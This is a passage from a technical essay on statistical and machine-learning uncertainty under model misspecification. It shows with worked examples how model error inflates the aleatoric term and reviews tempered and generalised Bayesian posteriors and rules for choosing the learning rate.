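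Under the identity, misfit should add the same amount to the fitted noise variance at every true noise level, provided that the networks fit equally well each time. For the Bayesian network, the fitted variance exceeds the true variance by 1.91, 2.20, 2.02 and 2.35, a roughly constant amount, while the true variance rises sixteenfold. The ensemble's excess varies more, between 1.6 and 2.7 (own calculation).

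A second experiment agrees with the prediction more closely. Zhang and colleagues took a large network that estimates the distance to every point in a photograph of a room, and added artificial noise to the measured distances that served as correct answers. For added variances of 0.01, 0.25 and 1, the estimated variances were 0.105, 0.344 and 1.093, which exceed the added variances by 0.095, 0.094 and 0.093. Some of this excess may be real noise, because the measurements had errors of their own, which this experiment can't separate from the network's.

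Zhang and colleagues also propose a correction, which estimates the noise in each observation along with its variance. For constant noise, they show that the corrected variance is the average squared residual minus the square of the average residual. This removes a constant error, such as when the fitted curve is too low by the same amount everywhere. The best line through the parabola is too high in the middle and too low at the ends, so its residuals average zero. The correction would then subtract nothing and leave the estimate at 0.0989 (own calculation). The correction helped in their experiments, for example reducing the estimate from 2.41 to 1.12, but they say the corrected estimator is still biased.

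### Noise that varies with the input

Many regression networks have a second output for the noise variance, so the model contains a function s²(x) instead of one number. If this function can take any shape, each x has its own minimisation problem. The expected log score at x is

½ log(2πs²(x)) + [σ²(x) + (f(x) − m(x))²] / (2s²(x))

By the same derivative as before, the minimum is at

s²(x) = σ²(x) + (f(x) − m(x))²

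The fitted variance at each input is the true variance there plus the squared misfit. Zhang and colleagues reach the same formula. (The version in the main text of Jiménez and colleagues has the observed outcome y in place of f(x), which would count the noise twice, but their appendix has the correct form.) The formula holds for any m(x), whatever the reason it differs from the truth. For example, when a heavy penalty shrinks the coefficient of x² from 1 to 0.8, the fitted variance at x = 1 is 0.05 instead of 0.01, even though the model can represent the true function (own calculation). Jiménez and colleagues found this kind of inflation in ensembles trained with regularisation.

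For a flat line at height 1/3 through the parabola, the fitted variance would be 0.121 at x = 0, fall to the correct 0.01 where the line crosses the curve, and rise to 0.454 at x = 1. Prediction intervals built from these variances contain at least 95% of the outcomes at every x (own calculation). This improves on the global variance, whose intervals are too narrow where the line is furthest from the curve. But the excess width still counts as aleatoric, and the fitted variances would be the same if the true mean were flat and the measurements were noisier at the ends.

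When the analyst fits the mean and the variance together, 1/3 is no longer the best height for the flat line. The log score divides each squared error by s²(x), so inputs with a high fitted variance have little influence on the line. The line moves down to about 0.15, where it stays close to the bottom of the parabola over a wider range of inputs. The error at x = 1 grows from 0.67 to 0.85, and the fitted variance there is 0.73. Averaged over the inputs, the aleatoric term rises to 0.13, more than with a single global variance (own calculation). Zhang and colleagues mention two earlier papers that observed worse mean predictions in practice when networks were trained on both outputs at once. They attribute this to the loss, which gives more weight to samples the network already predicts well.

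These formulas assume that s²(x) averages over many outcomes near x. A network flexible enough to pass through every training point leaves no residuals, so the fitted variance at those points goes to zero although the true noise is 0.01. Overfitting therefore causes the opposite error by making the aleatoric term too small.

### Noise fixed in advance

Sometimes the analyst chooses s² and never updates it. Training a network on mean squared error and later attaching an arbitrary variance to its predictions amounts to the same thing. The aleatoric term is then the value she chose, however badly the model fits.

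Suppose she knows from repeated measurements that the noise variance is 0.01, and fixes it at that value. The aleatoric term is then correct. The epistemic term averages 0.02/n, so after 10,000 observations the reported total variance is 0.010002, while the actual squared prediction error is 0.0989. Neither term includes the remaining 0.0889. Her 95% intervals contain about 38% of all outcomes and practically none at x = 1 (own calculation). Fixing the noise variance makes her forecasts much worse because nothing else in the model can represent the misfit.

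The table compares the three treatments of the noise in the limit of many observations (own calculation). The true noise variance is 0.01 everywhere.

| Noise in the model | Height of best line | Fitted variance at x = 0 | Fitted variance at x = 1 | Coverage at x = 1 | Model error (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One free parameter | 0.333 | 0.099 | 0.099 | 31% | 1.15 |
| Free function of x | 0.15 | 0.033 | 0.73 | nearly 100% | 0.84 |
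| Fixed at 0.01 | 0.333 | 0.010 | 0.010 | nearly 0% | 4.44 |

Fixed noise is common where computer simulations replace measurements. *Parameter uncertainties for imperfect surrogate models in the low-noise regime* (Swinburne and Perez, 2024) studies surrogate models, which are fast approximations fitted to the output of slow simulations, for example of the atoms in a material. These simulations are nearly deterministic, so misspecification is the main source of error, and standard Bayesian regression systematically understates the uncertainty.

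In the parabola example, where y = x² exactly, the misfit adds 444 nats to the expected log score of each prediction if the analyst sets the noise standard deviation to 0.01. At 0.001, it adds over 44,000 (own calculation). Swinburne and Perez derive conditions that any posterior must meet if its expected score is not to diverge as the noise goes to zero. The standard posterior does not meet these conditions, but they construct one that does, and its uncertainty stays finite however many observations there are per parameter.

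### Classification

A classifier has no separate noise parameter. Its predicted probabilities are both the forecast and the estimate of how random the label is, so model error enters the aleatoric term directly rather than through an inflated variance.

The standard example of a problem that no linear classifier can solve is XOR, short for "exclusive or". There are two inputs, each −1 or +1, and the label is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The four combinations are equally frequent, and the inputs determine the label completely, so the true aleatoric uncertainty is zero. Logistic regression predicts

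q(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂)))

At the KL-closest parameters, the error y − q(x) must average zero, and so must its products with x₁ and x₂. Half the labels are 1, both overall and at each value of x₁ or x₂, so a constant forecast of 0.5 meets all three conditions. This solution has a, b₁ and b₂ all equal to zero, and it is the only one because the expected log score is convex in the parameters and has positive curvature here.

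The forecast has an entropy of 1 bit at every input, and the aleatoric term approaches this value. The epistemic term averages about 3/(2n) nats for a model with three parameters, or 0.002 bits after 1,000 observations (own calculation). Adding the product x₁x₂ to the model makes every label predictable, but a reader of these two numbers would conclude that the label is a fair coin toss and that the analyst understands it almost perfectly.

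The entropy identity for Gaussian noise also holds for logistic regression. Let z = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, let y be the outcome (0 or 1), and let q be the forecast probability that y = 1. With natural logarithms, the log score is log(1 + eᶻ) − yz and the entropy of the forecast is log(1 + eᶻ) − qz, so they differ by (q − y)z. At the KL-closest parameters, the error q − y averages zero when multiplied by 1, x₁ or x₂. Since z is a weighted sum of these, (q − y)z also averages zero. The average entropy of the forecasts therefore equals the true entropy plus the KL divergence, as it does for Gaussian noise (own calculation). For XOR, the true entropy is 0 bits and the KL divergence is 1 bit.

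The identity also holds for the final layer of a classification network if training reaches the minimum without a penalty on that layer's weights, but only on average over the training data. A network that has memorised its training labels has almost no loss or entropy on that data, so the aleatoric term can leave out its errors on new inputs, as it does in regression with fixed noise.

### Errors in the shape of the distribution

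*Uncertainty estimation under model misspecification in neural network regression* (Cervera, Dätwyler and colleagues, 2021) gives an early demonstration with neural networks. In its main example, the outcome is near x³ − 50 or near x³ + 50 with equal probability, and the noise within each branch has variance 9. The paper compares networks that use a fixed Gaussian variance, a Gaussian variance that depends on the input, or a normalising flow, which transforms a simple distribution into one of almost any shape.

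Both Gaussian networks can learn the correct mean, x³, although it lies in a gap between two branches of outcomes. With 1,000 training points, the fixed-variance network gave a narrow forecast in this gap. A Bayesian version of it had an epistemic term close to zero throughout the training range. The network with a free variance spread its forecast over both branches, and its variance matched the total, 9 + 50² = 2,509.

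For smaller training sets of 50 points, Cervera and colleagues report average test log scores (lower is better) of 144.46 for the fixed variance, 5.40 for the free variance and 3.82 for the flow. Bayesian versions scored 144.86, 5.41 and 3.75, so averaging over a posterior made almost no difference. The score of 144.46 follows from the reported squared error of 2,564 and a fixed variance of 9 (own calculation). This implies that the forecast failed even with the variance fixed at the true noise within each branch.

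The two formulas for the aleatoric term also give different results in this example. With the variance formula, only misfit in the mean counts as model error. The mean is right here, so the squared misfit is zero and the fitted variance of 2,509 is the true variance of y at every x. With the entropy formula, misfit in the shape of the distribution counts too. The best Gaussian has an aleatoric term of 5.33 nats, while the true entropy is only 3.21 nats, because an outcome near one of two known values is much less uncertain than one spread over the whole range between them. The difference of 2.12 nats is model error (own calculation).

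A Gaussian with a free covariance matrix can also miss the shape less obviously. Cervera and colleagues constructed outcomes with two components that are strongly correlated within each of two peaks but uncorrelated overall. Each component looks Gaussian by itself. Because the overall covariance was already simple, freeing it only lowered the score from 8.46 to 8.45, while the flow scored 7.97.

They also trained networks to predict steering angles from a car's front camera, using recordings of human driving. The scores were −2.00 with a fixed variance, −2.76 with a free one and −2.91 with a flow. Most of the gain came from freeing the variance, and the further gain of 0.15 from the flow is not much larger than the standard errors of about 0.1.

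Flexible noise can score worse than fixed noise when data are scarce. On a simpler problem, a cubic curve with plain Gaussian noise and 20 training points, the fixed variance scored 2.70, the free variance 3.36 and the flow 3.43 (lower is better). A fixed variance is hard to beat if it suits the problem, but the analyst may not be able to tell whether it does from the score on the training data alone.

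Cervera and colleagues divide epistemic uncertainty into uncertainty about which distribution in the model is closest to the truth, which the posterior represents, and uncertainty about whether the model contains the truth at all. In their example, the Bayesian network's epistemic term vanishes, but the second kind of uncertainty remains. Practitioners usually leave it out because it is difficult to estimate for neural networks.

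## Whether model error should be called epistemic

An analyst who has fitted a straight line to the parabola could argue that "noise" is the correct label for the model's error. She wanted to know how far outcomes typically fall from the best line, and the fitted noise variance of 0.0989 measures that. More observations will not lower this variance, and many authors call uncertainty "aleatoric" when collecting more data cannot reduce it. Whether she is right depends on whether "reducible" means reducible by adding observations, by changing the model, or by changing the inputs.

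Kato and colleagues sketch three views of how misspecification relates to epistemic uncertainty. On the first, the model is large enough to contain the truth, so there is no model error to classify. On the second, the truth lies outside the model, but researchers ignore this and define epistemic uncertainty as the gap between what a method has learned from n observations and what it would learn from infinitely many. On the third, epistemic uncertainty also includes the gap between that infinite-data limit and the truth. They think most practitioners write as if their model contained the truth, although it rarely does. They also complain that the disagreement makes published epistemic estimates hard to compare.

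### The case for "epistemic"

Hüllermeier and Waegeman count model error as epistemic. They classify uncertainty about the best parameter and uncertainty about the right kind of model this way because both come from not knowing the best possible predictor. Someone who doesn't know whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail may give each answer a probability of 0.5, as for a coin toss, but she could look the word up. The logistic regression's forecast of 0.5 for every XOR label is like her guess, since the inputs determine the label completely.

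Jiménez and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the bias-variance decomposition. A method's expected loss, averaged over repeated datasets and training runs, is the sum of the true aleatoric uncertainty, a bias term and a variance term. If epistemic uncertainty means the expected deviation of the forecast from the truth, then it includes both bias and variance, but the usual measures of epistemic uncertainty omit the bias.

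One difficulty with calling model error epistemic is that an analyst can be wrong without being uncertain. If her posterior has settled on the flat line, she is confident in a wrong answer about the curve, and she has no representation of how wrong she might be. Hüllermeier and Waegeman recognize this problem. To represent this uncertainty, she would need to spread her belief over a collection of candidate models, and they doubt that this is feasible in practice.

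### Aleatoric relative to a model

The analyst's reply has support in the engineering literature. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory if she does not. Hüllermeier and Waegeman quote them as saying that the two concepts are unambiguous only "within the confines of a model of analysis". A good argument for this is that an absolute standard might leave almost nothing aleatory, since even a coin toss becomes predictable with enough physics. Any analysis has to fix a set of candidate models, and the analyst's set contained only straight lines.

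But the criterion covers refining models as well as gathering data. An analyst who realises that she could add an x² term must call the misfit epistemic, while one who never thinks of it may call it aleatory. The data and the fitted line are the same for both, so the label depends on what the modeller can foresee. This can work when engineers discuss each source of uncertainty. Li's *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* gives the example of wind loads on a building. The wind is random, but engineers estimate its statistics from historical records, so the uncertainty in their model of the randomness is epistemic. National Academies Press' *Treatment of Uncertainty* describes a committee that insisted that earthquake hazard analysts likewise keep the two kinds separate and show users the full epistemic part. The entropy and variance formulas, however, put the misfit in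 the aleatoric term whatever the analyst foresees.

The defence also fails for errors that come from training. Jiménez and colleagues trained an ensemble on a curve that oscillates sharply at small x, where the noise is close to zero. The networks could in principle represent the curve, but regularisation kept them from learning it there. The aleatoric term was too large in that region and the epistemic term stayed low. Even someone who takes the network architecture as given can't call this error irreducible, because weaker regularisation might remove it.

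### A missing curve and a hidden variable

A second example helps separate the choice of model from the choice of inputs. Let y = zx plus noise with variance 0.01, where z is drawn independently for each observation and is +1 or −1 with equal probability. As before, x is spread evenly between −1 and 1. The analyst records x but not z, so at each x she sees some outcomes near x and others near −x.

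Given x alone, the mean of y is zero and its variance is x² + 0.01, which averages 0.343. The best straight line is flat at zero, which is the true mean at every x, so the squared misfit is zero and the whole 0.343 is aleatoric. No other function of x would predict y with a lower expected squared error. If z were also recorded, an analyst could predict y with an error variance of only 0.01 (own calculation).

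The straight-line model still gets the shape of the distribution wrong, since it replaces two narrow peaks with one wide Gaussian. This lowers its expected log score by about 1.15 nats. A model with the correct two peaks would have no model error, yet recording z would still improve its expected log score by about 0.62 nats (own calculation). So uncertainty can be reducible even when there is no model error.

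Now suppose the analyst does record z, but fits

y = a + bx + cz + Gaussian noise

The best values of a, b and c are all zero. The forecast and the fitted variance of 0.343 are the same as before. But z is now one of the inputs, so the true variance given the inputs is 0.01 and the other 0.333 is misfit. She can remove the misfit by adding the product zx to the model. The table compares the three cases in the limit of many observations (own calculation). The epistemic term goes to zero in all of them.

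| Data | Inputs | Model for the mean | Fitted noise variance | True variance given the inputs | Mean squared misfit | What would remove the excess over 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parabola | x | a + bx | 0.099 | 0.010 | 0.089 | Adding x² |
| Flipping slope | x | a + bx | 0.343 | 0.343 | 0 | Recording z and adding zx |
| Flipping slope | x and z | a + bx + cz | 0.343 | 0.010 | 0.333 | Adding zx |

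Recording z turned 0.333 of aleatoric variance into model error without changing any outcome or forecast. Hüllermeier and Waegeman argue more generally that extra features reduce aleatoric uncertainty but increase epistemic uncertainty, because the larger model is harder to fit. Calling error "irreducible" therefore requires specifying the inputs and the model class. The parabola's misfit is irreducible for straight lines in x but reducible for quadratics in x. No model that uses only x can reduce the variance from the flipping slope.

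This partly agrees with Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, since the data don't determine which inputs to use. Once the analyst has chosen them, however, the aleatoric uncertainty depends only on the true distribution of y given those inputs, not on her choice of model. The straight line's 0.0889 is therefore wrongly counted as aleatoric.

### Objections to having only two kinds

How the data arise matters too. If z had kept one value throughout, the slope would have been an ordinary parameter, and a few observations would have revealed it. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) constructs a case in which no amount of training data reveals a fixed unknown. All training inputs are at x = 0, where the labels are fair coin tosses. At x = 1 the label equals a hidden bit, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The mutual information at x = 1 stays at one bit for any number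 of training observations, but a single observation at x = 1 would reduce it to zero.

Young concludes that epistemic uncertainty cannot be defined both as mutual information and as whatever vanishes with more training data. The paper proposes three categories: aleatoric uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data would remove, and epistemic uncertainty that only data from elsewhere would remove. In a noisier version, where the label at x = 1 differs from the hidden bit one time in ten, the epistemic term stays at 0.368 nats under ordinary sampling, but ten observations at x = 1 bring its expected value below 0.0061 nats (own calculation from Young's bound).

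None of Young's three categories includes model error, because Young assumes that one of the analyst's candidate distributions is true. For the straight line, by contrast, the epistemic term vanishes while the error remains.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* argues for abandoning the labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic". The paper finds that researchers have used "epistemic" for at least three different quantities and "aleatoric" for at least four: the entropy of the forecast after infinite data, the entropy of the process that generates the training data, the entropy of the evaluation data, and the expected entropy of the individual forecasts. It proposes distinguishing instead between a forecast's own uncertainty, its performance against outside data, and the spread of those data.

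At x = 1, the line fitted to the parabola gives a forecast with a variance of 0.099 but an expected squared error of 0.454. The real outcomes have a variance of 0.01, so the remaining 0.444 of the squared error is the discrepancy between forecast and truth (own calculation). Measuring this discrepancy doesn't depend on whether it is called epistemic, but it does require outcomes from outside the model.

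The paper also defines reducible uncertainty as the expected fall in the forecast's uncertainty as data accumulate without limit. The definition requires a loss function, a learning method and a policy for collecting data. The policy doesn't affect the final uncertainty if the model is correct, the Bayesian updating is exact and the inputs cover the whole range, but it does if the model is wrong. Uncertainty can then rise as data accumulate. For the parabola, the fitted noise variance rises when an analyst who has sampled only the middle of the range then samples all of it.

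This definition is more careful than the usual vocabulary, but it doesn't settle the analyst's dispute. The misfit is irreducible under it for someone who will only ever fit straight lines, but becomes reducible if the learning method can change.

McLatchie and colleagues instead hold that misspecification leaves an uncertainty about parameters that no amount of data removes. If different parameter values explain different parts of the data, their posterior weights each value by how much of the data it explains best, and it collapses to a point only when the model is correct. This uncertainty is spread over parameters, as epistemic uncertainty is, but it persists like noise. An advantage of their posterior is that it keeps a visible sign of misspecification that the standard posterior loses.

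The flipping slope shows that this sign is ambiguous. Suppose the analyst fixes the noise variance at 0.01 and keeps only x as an input. Giving half the weight to slope +1 and half to slope −1 produces the true distribution of y, so this weighting has the best possible expected log score. The variance formula would then give an epistemic term of x², or 0.333 on average, however much data the analyst collected (own calculation). But all of this variance is aleatoric given x. Persistent disagreement between parameter values shows that no single value is adequate, but the cause may be a missing input as easily as a curve the model can't fit.

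### A variance that is right on average

The analyst's best argument is that her fitted variance is reliable in Grünwald and van Ommen's sense, meaning that it correctly forecasts the average squared error of her predictions.

The fitted variance is useful for predicting total error. Someone who will make 1,000 predictions with the line should expect squared errors that add up to about 98.9. If she used the true noise variance instead, she would expect a total of only 10 (own calculation). The fitted variance is therefore the right figure for setting aside reserves against total losses, whether those losses come from noise or misfit.

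The guarantee holds on average over the inputs, so it can fail at any particular one. Hüllermeier and Waegeman observe that a patient cares how reliable her own test result is, not how reliable the test is on average. The guarantee also applies only if future inputs come from the same distribution as those used for fitting. If future inputs all lie between 0.8 and 1, the line's average squared error is 0.251, about two and a half times the reported variance (own calculation).

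### Decisions that still go wrong

If a program chooses where to collect data by maximising mutual information, and the model is a line with known noise variance, it will take every observation at x = −1 or x = 1, because the mutual information is highest at the ends of the range. The parabola's height is 1 at both ends, so the fitted line will be flat. The residuals at those two inputs are pure noise, so an analyst who estimates the noise variance from them gets the correct 0.01, and the epistemic term is nearly zero. Yet the line's average squared error over the whole range is 0.543, against 0.0989 if the inputs had been spread evenly (own calculation). Both reported terms are small because the program took no observations in the middle of the range, where the line fits badly. For the flipping slope, no choice of x would help, and the analyst would need to start recording z.

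Wimmer and colleagues mention another use of epistemic estimates, which is deciding when to call in a human. A rule that defers when the epistemic term is high will stop deferring as the posterior concentrates, even at x = 1, where the line fits the parabola worst. Deferring when total uncertainty is high works better if the fitted noise variance can depend on x, because that variance is then largest at the ends in both examples. But high total uncertainty doesn't show whether the human will do any better. At x = 1, an expert who knows the parabola can predict with an error variance of 0.01. For the flipping slope, an expert who sees only x has an error variance of 1.01, the same as the model's, and can improve on it only by also observing z (own calculation).

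The third decision is whether to change the model, and a low epistemic term can lead the analyst to the wrong choice. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with a classifier that assumes one class fills a rectangle. If the rectangle's sides must be parallel to the axes, the data determine the class of two out of three new points. If the rectangle may also be tilted, the same data determine none of them. The narrower assumption produces more certainty whether or not it is true. Similarly, when the analyst adds x² to the line, with known noise variance, the average mutual information rises from 1/n to 1.5/n nats, while the expected squared error falls from about 0.099 to 0.01 for large n (own calculation). She would keep the line if she chose the model with the smaller epistemic term.

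For safety-critical uses, Jiménez and colleagues advise treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds on reducible uncertainty, and assessing bias separately with held-out data or expert knowledge.

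## What tempered and generalised posteriors change

An obvious response to an overconfident posterior is to give the data less weight. After 60 heads and 40 tails, Bayes' rule put the odds on the 0.9 coin model at 9²⁰ to one, although the real chance of heads was 0.6. If the analyst counts each toss as a tenth of a toss, the odds are only 9², or 81 to one. But they reach 9²⁰ to one again after 600 heads and 400 tails (own calculation), so she becomes just as confident in the same wrong model after ten times as many tosses.

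### Raising the likelihood to a power

Counting each observation as a fraction η of an observation means raising the likelihood to the power η:

p_η(θ | D) ∝ p(θ) × [p(y₁ | x₁, θ) × … × p(yₙ | xₙ, θ)]^η

Raising the likelihood in Bayes' rule to a power η, called the learning rate, gives a power posterior, which many papers call a tempered or fractional posterior. Setting η to 1 gives the standard posterior, and setting it to 0 gives the prior. A very large η puts nearly all the probability on the maximum-likelihood estimate.

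The original motivation for tempering came mostly from the case where the model is correct. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (Wu and Martin, 2020) recounts that Walker and Hjort showed in 2001 that, in this case, any η below 1 guarantees convergence to the truth under weaker conditions on the prior than η = 1 needs. Misspecification is another reason to temper, since a likelihood known to be wrong arguably deserves less weight relative to the prior.

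The cost function from the derivation of posterior concentration makes the effect easy to see. The power posterior is the distribution Q that minimises

average over Q of [−(1/n) Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ)] + KL(Q‖prior)/(nη)

The learning rate η appears only in the product nη, which acts as an effective sample size. When nη is large, the posterior is approximately Gaussian around the maximum-likelihood estimate, with covariance H⁻¹/(nη) instead of H⁻¹/n. A learning rate of 0.1 thus multiplies the posterior variances by ten and leaves the centre unchanged. But for any fixed η above zero, nη grows without limit as n does, so the penalty vanishes and the posterior concentrates around the same KL-closest parameter as when η = 1.

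### Replacing the likelihood with a loss

Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, started from a different complaint. Someone who wants to learn only a median must, under standard Bayes, first specify a model for the whole distribution of the data and then treat it as true. They propose that she choose a loss ℓ(θ, y) whose expected value is lowest at the quantity she wants, such as |θ − y| for the median. She then updates her prior by

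p(θ | D) ∝ p(θ) × exp(−η × [ℓ(θ, y₁) + … + ℓ(θ, yₙ)])

This is a generalised posterior, also called a Gibbs posterior. It equals the power posterior when the loss is minus the log-likelihood.

They justify this formula by arguing that beliefs should not depend on how the analyst batches the data. Updating on y₁ and then on y₂ should give the same result as updating on both together. The exponential form meets this requirement because multiplying the exponentials adds the losses. The same requirement forces the penalty for moving away from the prior to be a KL divergence. With a chi-squared penalty, for example, each update multiplies the prior by one minus half the centred loss. Two successive updates then produce a term containing the product of the two losses, but a single joint update does not (own calculation).

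The formula does not determine η. Suppose the analyst wants the median length of a journey. Recording times in hours instead of minutes divides every loss by 60, so the same journeys count for a sixtieth as much against the prior. The best θ describes the same duration either way, but the width of the posterior changes. This can't happen under standard Bayes, because a probability density has to integrate to one, which fixes the scale of its logarithm. *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (2026) therefore treats η as part of the specification of the decision problem. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) requires the loss to be calibrated against the prior, since otherwise the posterior loses its probabilistic meaning.

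### How much tempering the straight line needs

The line fitted to the parabola has a mean squared misfit of 0.0889 and a fitted noise variance of 0.0989. Suppose the analyst holds the noise at that fitted value, uses a prior too wide to matter, and tempers the posterior for the intercept and slope. The epistemic term in the variance formula, averaged over the inputs, is then

2 × 0.0989 / (nη)

To make it as large as the misfit, she needs nη = 2 × 0.0989/0.0889, or about 2.2, so her 10,000 observations would have to count as about two. The table shows how far ordinary learning rates are from giving that value (own calculation). The actual squared prediction error is 0.0989 in every row.

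| Learning rate | Effective sample size | Epistemic term | Reported total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.000020 | 0.0989 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.00020 | 0.0991 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.0020 | 0.1009 |
| 0.00022 | 2.2 | 0.0889 | 0.1878 |

In the last row, the epistemic term is right on average, but the total is nearly twice what it should be because the fitted noise already includes the misfit and tempering adds it again. With 100,000 observations, the analyst would have to cut η by another factor of ten to get the same values.

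The extra spread is also in the wrong places. At input x, the epistemic term is 0.0444 × (1 + 3x²), which depends only on the distance from the centre of the data. The term is 0.089 at x = 0.58, where the line crosses the parabola and has no error, but only 0.044 at x = 0, where the squared misfit is 0.111 (own calculation). If a curve departed from the line only in a narrow bump at the centre, the epistemic term would be smallest where the line's error was largest.

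Tempering does better if the analyst knows that the noise variance is 0.01 and fixes it there. Matching the misfit then takes an nη of 0.225, so 10,000 observations count as less than a quarter of one. The reported total averages 0.0989, as it should, and its two terms are also right on average. The 95% intervals contain 97% of outcomes at x = 1 and 89% at x = 0, and the model error is 1.12 nats, against 4.44 for the untempered posterior with the same fixed noise (own calculation). Part of this improvement is luck, because the parabola's misfit is largest at the ends of the range, where a tempered line also spreads most. The analyst would also have to know the size of the misfit beforehand to choose η.

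### When the learning rate stops affecting predictions

In a separate paper from the one on predictively oriented posteriors, McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of the pattern in the table. They compare the forecast averaged over the power posterior with the plug-in forecast, which uses only the maximum-likelihood estimate. They measure the gap by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Under their assumptions, this distance goes to zero as n grows, uniformly over all learning rates in a fixed range such as 0.01 to 100. Any two learning rates in that range therefore give almost the same forecast when n is large.

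The theorem has two main conditions. First, parameters close to the KL-closest value θ* must give forecasts close to that of θ*, which regular parametric models satisfy. Second, the posterior must concentrate around θ*, with the probability outside a shrinking neighbourhood falling exponentially in nη times the squared radius. The maximum-likelihood estimate must also converge to θ*, and none of these conditions requires the model to be correct.

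The proof bounds the distance between the averaged forecast and the forecast at θ* by an average of distances over the posterior. This average is small because parameters inside the neighbourhood give similar forecasts and those outside it have almost no probability. The plug-in forecast also converges to the forecast at θ*, so the averaged and plug-in forecasts approach each other. The result extends to learning rates that fall as n grows, as long as they fall no faster than log(n)/n.

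In the simplest experiment, McLatchie and colleagues drew n observations from a standard Gaussian and estimated only its mean, with 1,000 replications and learning rates η from 0.01 to 100. The distance from the true distribution barely changed with η above a threshold that seemed to fall like 1/√n. Under their formula for the expected KL divergence with a flat prior, lowering η from 1 to 0.01 raises the divergence from 0.005 to 0.099 nats at 100 observations, but only from 0.00005 to 0.00007 nats at 10,000 (own calculation).

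A repeat of the experiment used data from a Student-t distribution with ten degrees of freedom, whose tails are heavier than the model allows. The curves flattened as before, but the distance from the truth never reached zero, because every learning rate led to the same wrong Gaussian. In a misspecified regression with five inputs, half the outcomes came from a narrow distribution around zero that did not depend on the inputs. The choice of learning rate η again had less effect as the sample grew.

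The theorem is about large samples, and McLatchie and colleagues show that the learning rate can matter in small ones. For a coin that lands heads six times in ten, five tosses all come up tails about 1% of the time (own calculation). The plug-in forecast then gives heads a probability of zero, the worst possible prediction, and any finite η would have done better. In their simulations of this kind, the learning rate still made some difference at 100 observations. Tempering can also help when the prior is good. With a prior centred on the true mean, small learning rates clearly beat η = 1 in small samples, but the advantage disappeared as n grew.

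For the straight line, a moderate learning rate may therefore improve a forecast from 20 observations but can't represent the misfit at 10,000. McLatchie and colleagues reach the same conclusion about coverage. Under a wrong model, the forecast at θ* is miscalibrated, so any tempered forecast that converges to it is too.

### Matching information, bootstrap spread or coverage

Most rules for choosing the learning rate η are designed for goals other than prediction. Wu and Martin compare several rules, including SafeBayes (discussed below), which scores values of η by sequential prediction.

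Holmes and Walker's information-matching rule sets η so that a single real observation moves the prior as far, on average, as would be expected if the fitted model were true. For a Gaussian model with assumed standard deviation σ and true standard deviation σ*, correct interval coverage requires η = (σ/σ*)². The rule gives at best the square root of that, and its η approaches 1 as the prior widens. When σ = 1 and σ* = 3, its 95% intervals contain the true mean at most 74% of the time, compared with 49% for η = 1 (own calculation). This agrees with the simulations, where the rule's coverage fell as misspecification grew.

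Lyddon and colleagues use a bootstrap that refits the model many times with random weights on the observations. They choose η so that the posterior's overall spread matches that of the refitted estimates. Syring and Martin target coverage directly. They draw bootstrap samples from the data, compute a 95% posterior region for each, and adjust η until 95% of the regions contain the estimate from the original data. This takes much more computation, and Wu and Martin note that nobody has yet proved it gives valid coverage.

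The table shows the results of applying the three rules to the straight line with noise fixed at 0.01, in the limit of many observations (own calculation). It also gives the coverage of nominal 95% regions in two of Wu and Martin's experiments. In the regression experiment, the noise was a hundred times as large at one end of an input's range as at the other. In the logistic experiment, the assumed shape of the probability curve was badly wrong.

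| Rule | η for the straight line | Regression, 400 observations | Logistic, 100 observations | Logistic, 400 observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information matching | 0.30 or more | 81% | 73% | 23% |
| Bootstrap matching | 0.093 | 69% | 73% | 24% |
| Interval coverage | 0.10 for a, 0.07 for b | 95% | 74% | 24% |

All of these learning rates for the line stay constant as n grows, so they only delay the posterior's concentration. For the posterior's spread to match the misfit at 10,000 observations, η would have to be 0.0000225. Like the sandwich covariance, the rules are designed to reflect the sampling error in the estimate of θ*, not the distance between θ* and the truth. In the regression experiment, the mean squared error of the estimated coefficients was the same under every rule, as expected if η changes the posterior's spread but hardly moves its centre.

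In the logistic experiment, the quantity of interest differed from what the wrong model estimated. The target was the clinical improvement above which patients are more likely than not to say that a treatment worked. As the sample grew from 100 to 400, the intervals shrank to about half their length around a wrong threshold, and coverage collapsed under every rule.

Wu and Martin then replaced the logistic model with a generalised posterior whose loss counts how many patients a given threshold misclassifies. The desired threshold minimises this loss by definition. With η set for interval coverage, the intervals contained the true threshold 96% of the time at 400 observations, but they were nearly three times as long as the logistic ones. Here the generalised posterior repaired an error caused by misspecification by changing what the analyst estimates. This was possible because she wanted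 one number and could write down a loss for it.

Robust losses also change the target. Jewson explains that the log score goes to infinity as the density of an outcome goes to zero, so a single outlier can move the KL-closest parameter a long way. Replacing the log score with Huber's loss, or with one derived from a different divergence, limits the influence of outliers. Many of these losses still lead to the true parameter when the model is correct, though less efficiently, but they lead to different parameters when it is wrong.

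For the parabola, minimising absolute instead of squared error lowers the flat line from 0.333 to about 0.25, which makes it more accurate in the middle and less accurate at the ends (own calculation, neglecting the noise). The new line is still wrong, and the posterior concentrates around it just as surely. McLatchie and colleagues note that their theorem also covers such generalised posteriors when its conditions hold.

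### Learning rates that fall with the sample size

To keep the epistemic term from vanishing as n grows, an analyst has to let the learning rate η fall like 1/n. In *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026) found that one common tuning method does this automatically. They simulated outcomes that depend on three inputs, then fitted a regression that omits one of them and fixes the noise variance at 1. They chose η by leave-one-out cross-validation of the log score, which scores each observation under a forecast fitted to all the others. Over 1,000 replications at each sample size, the chosen η fell roughly like n to the power −1.04.

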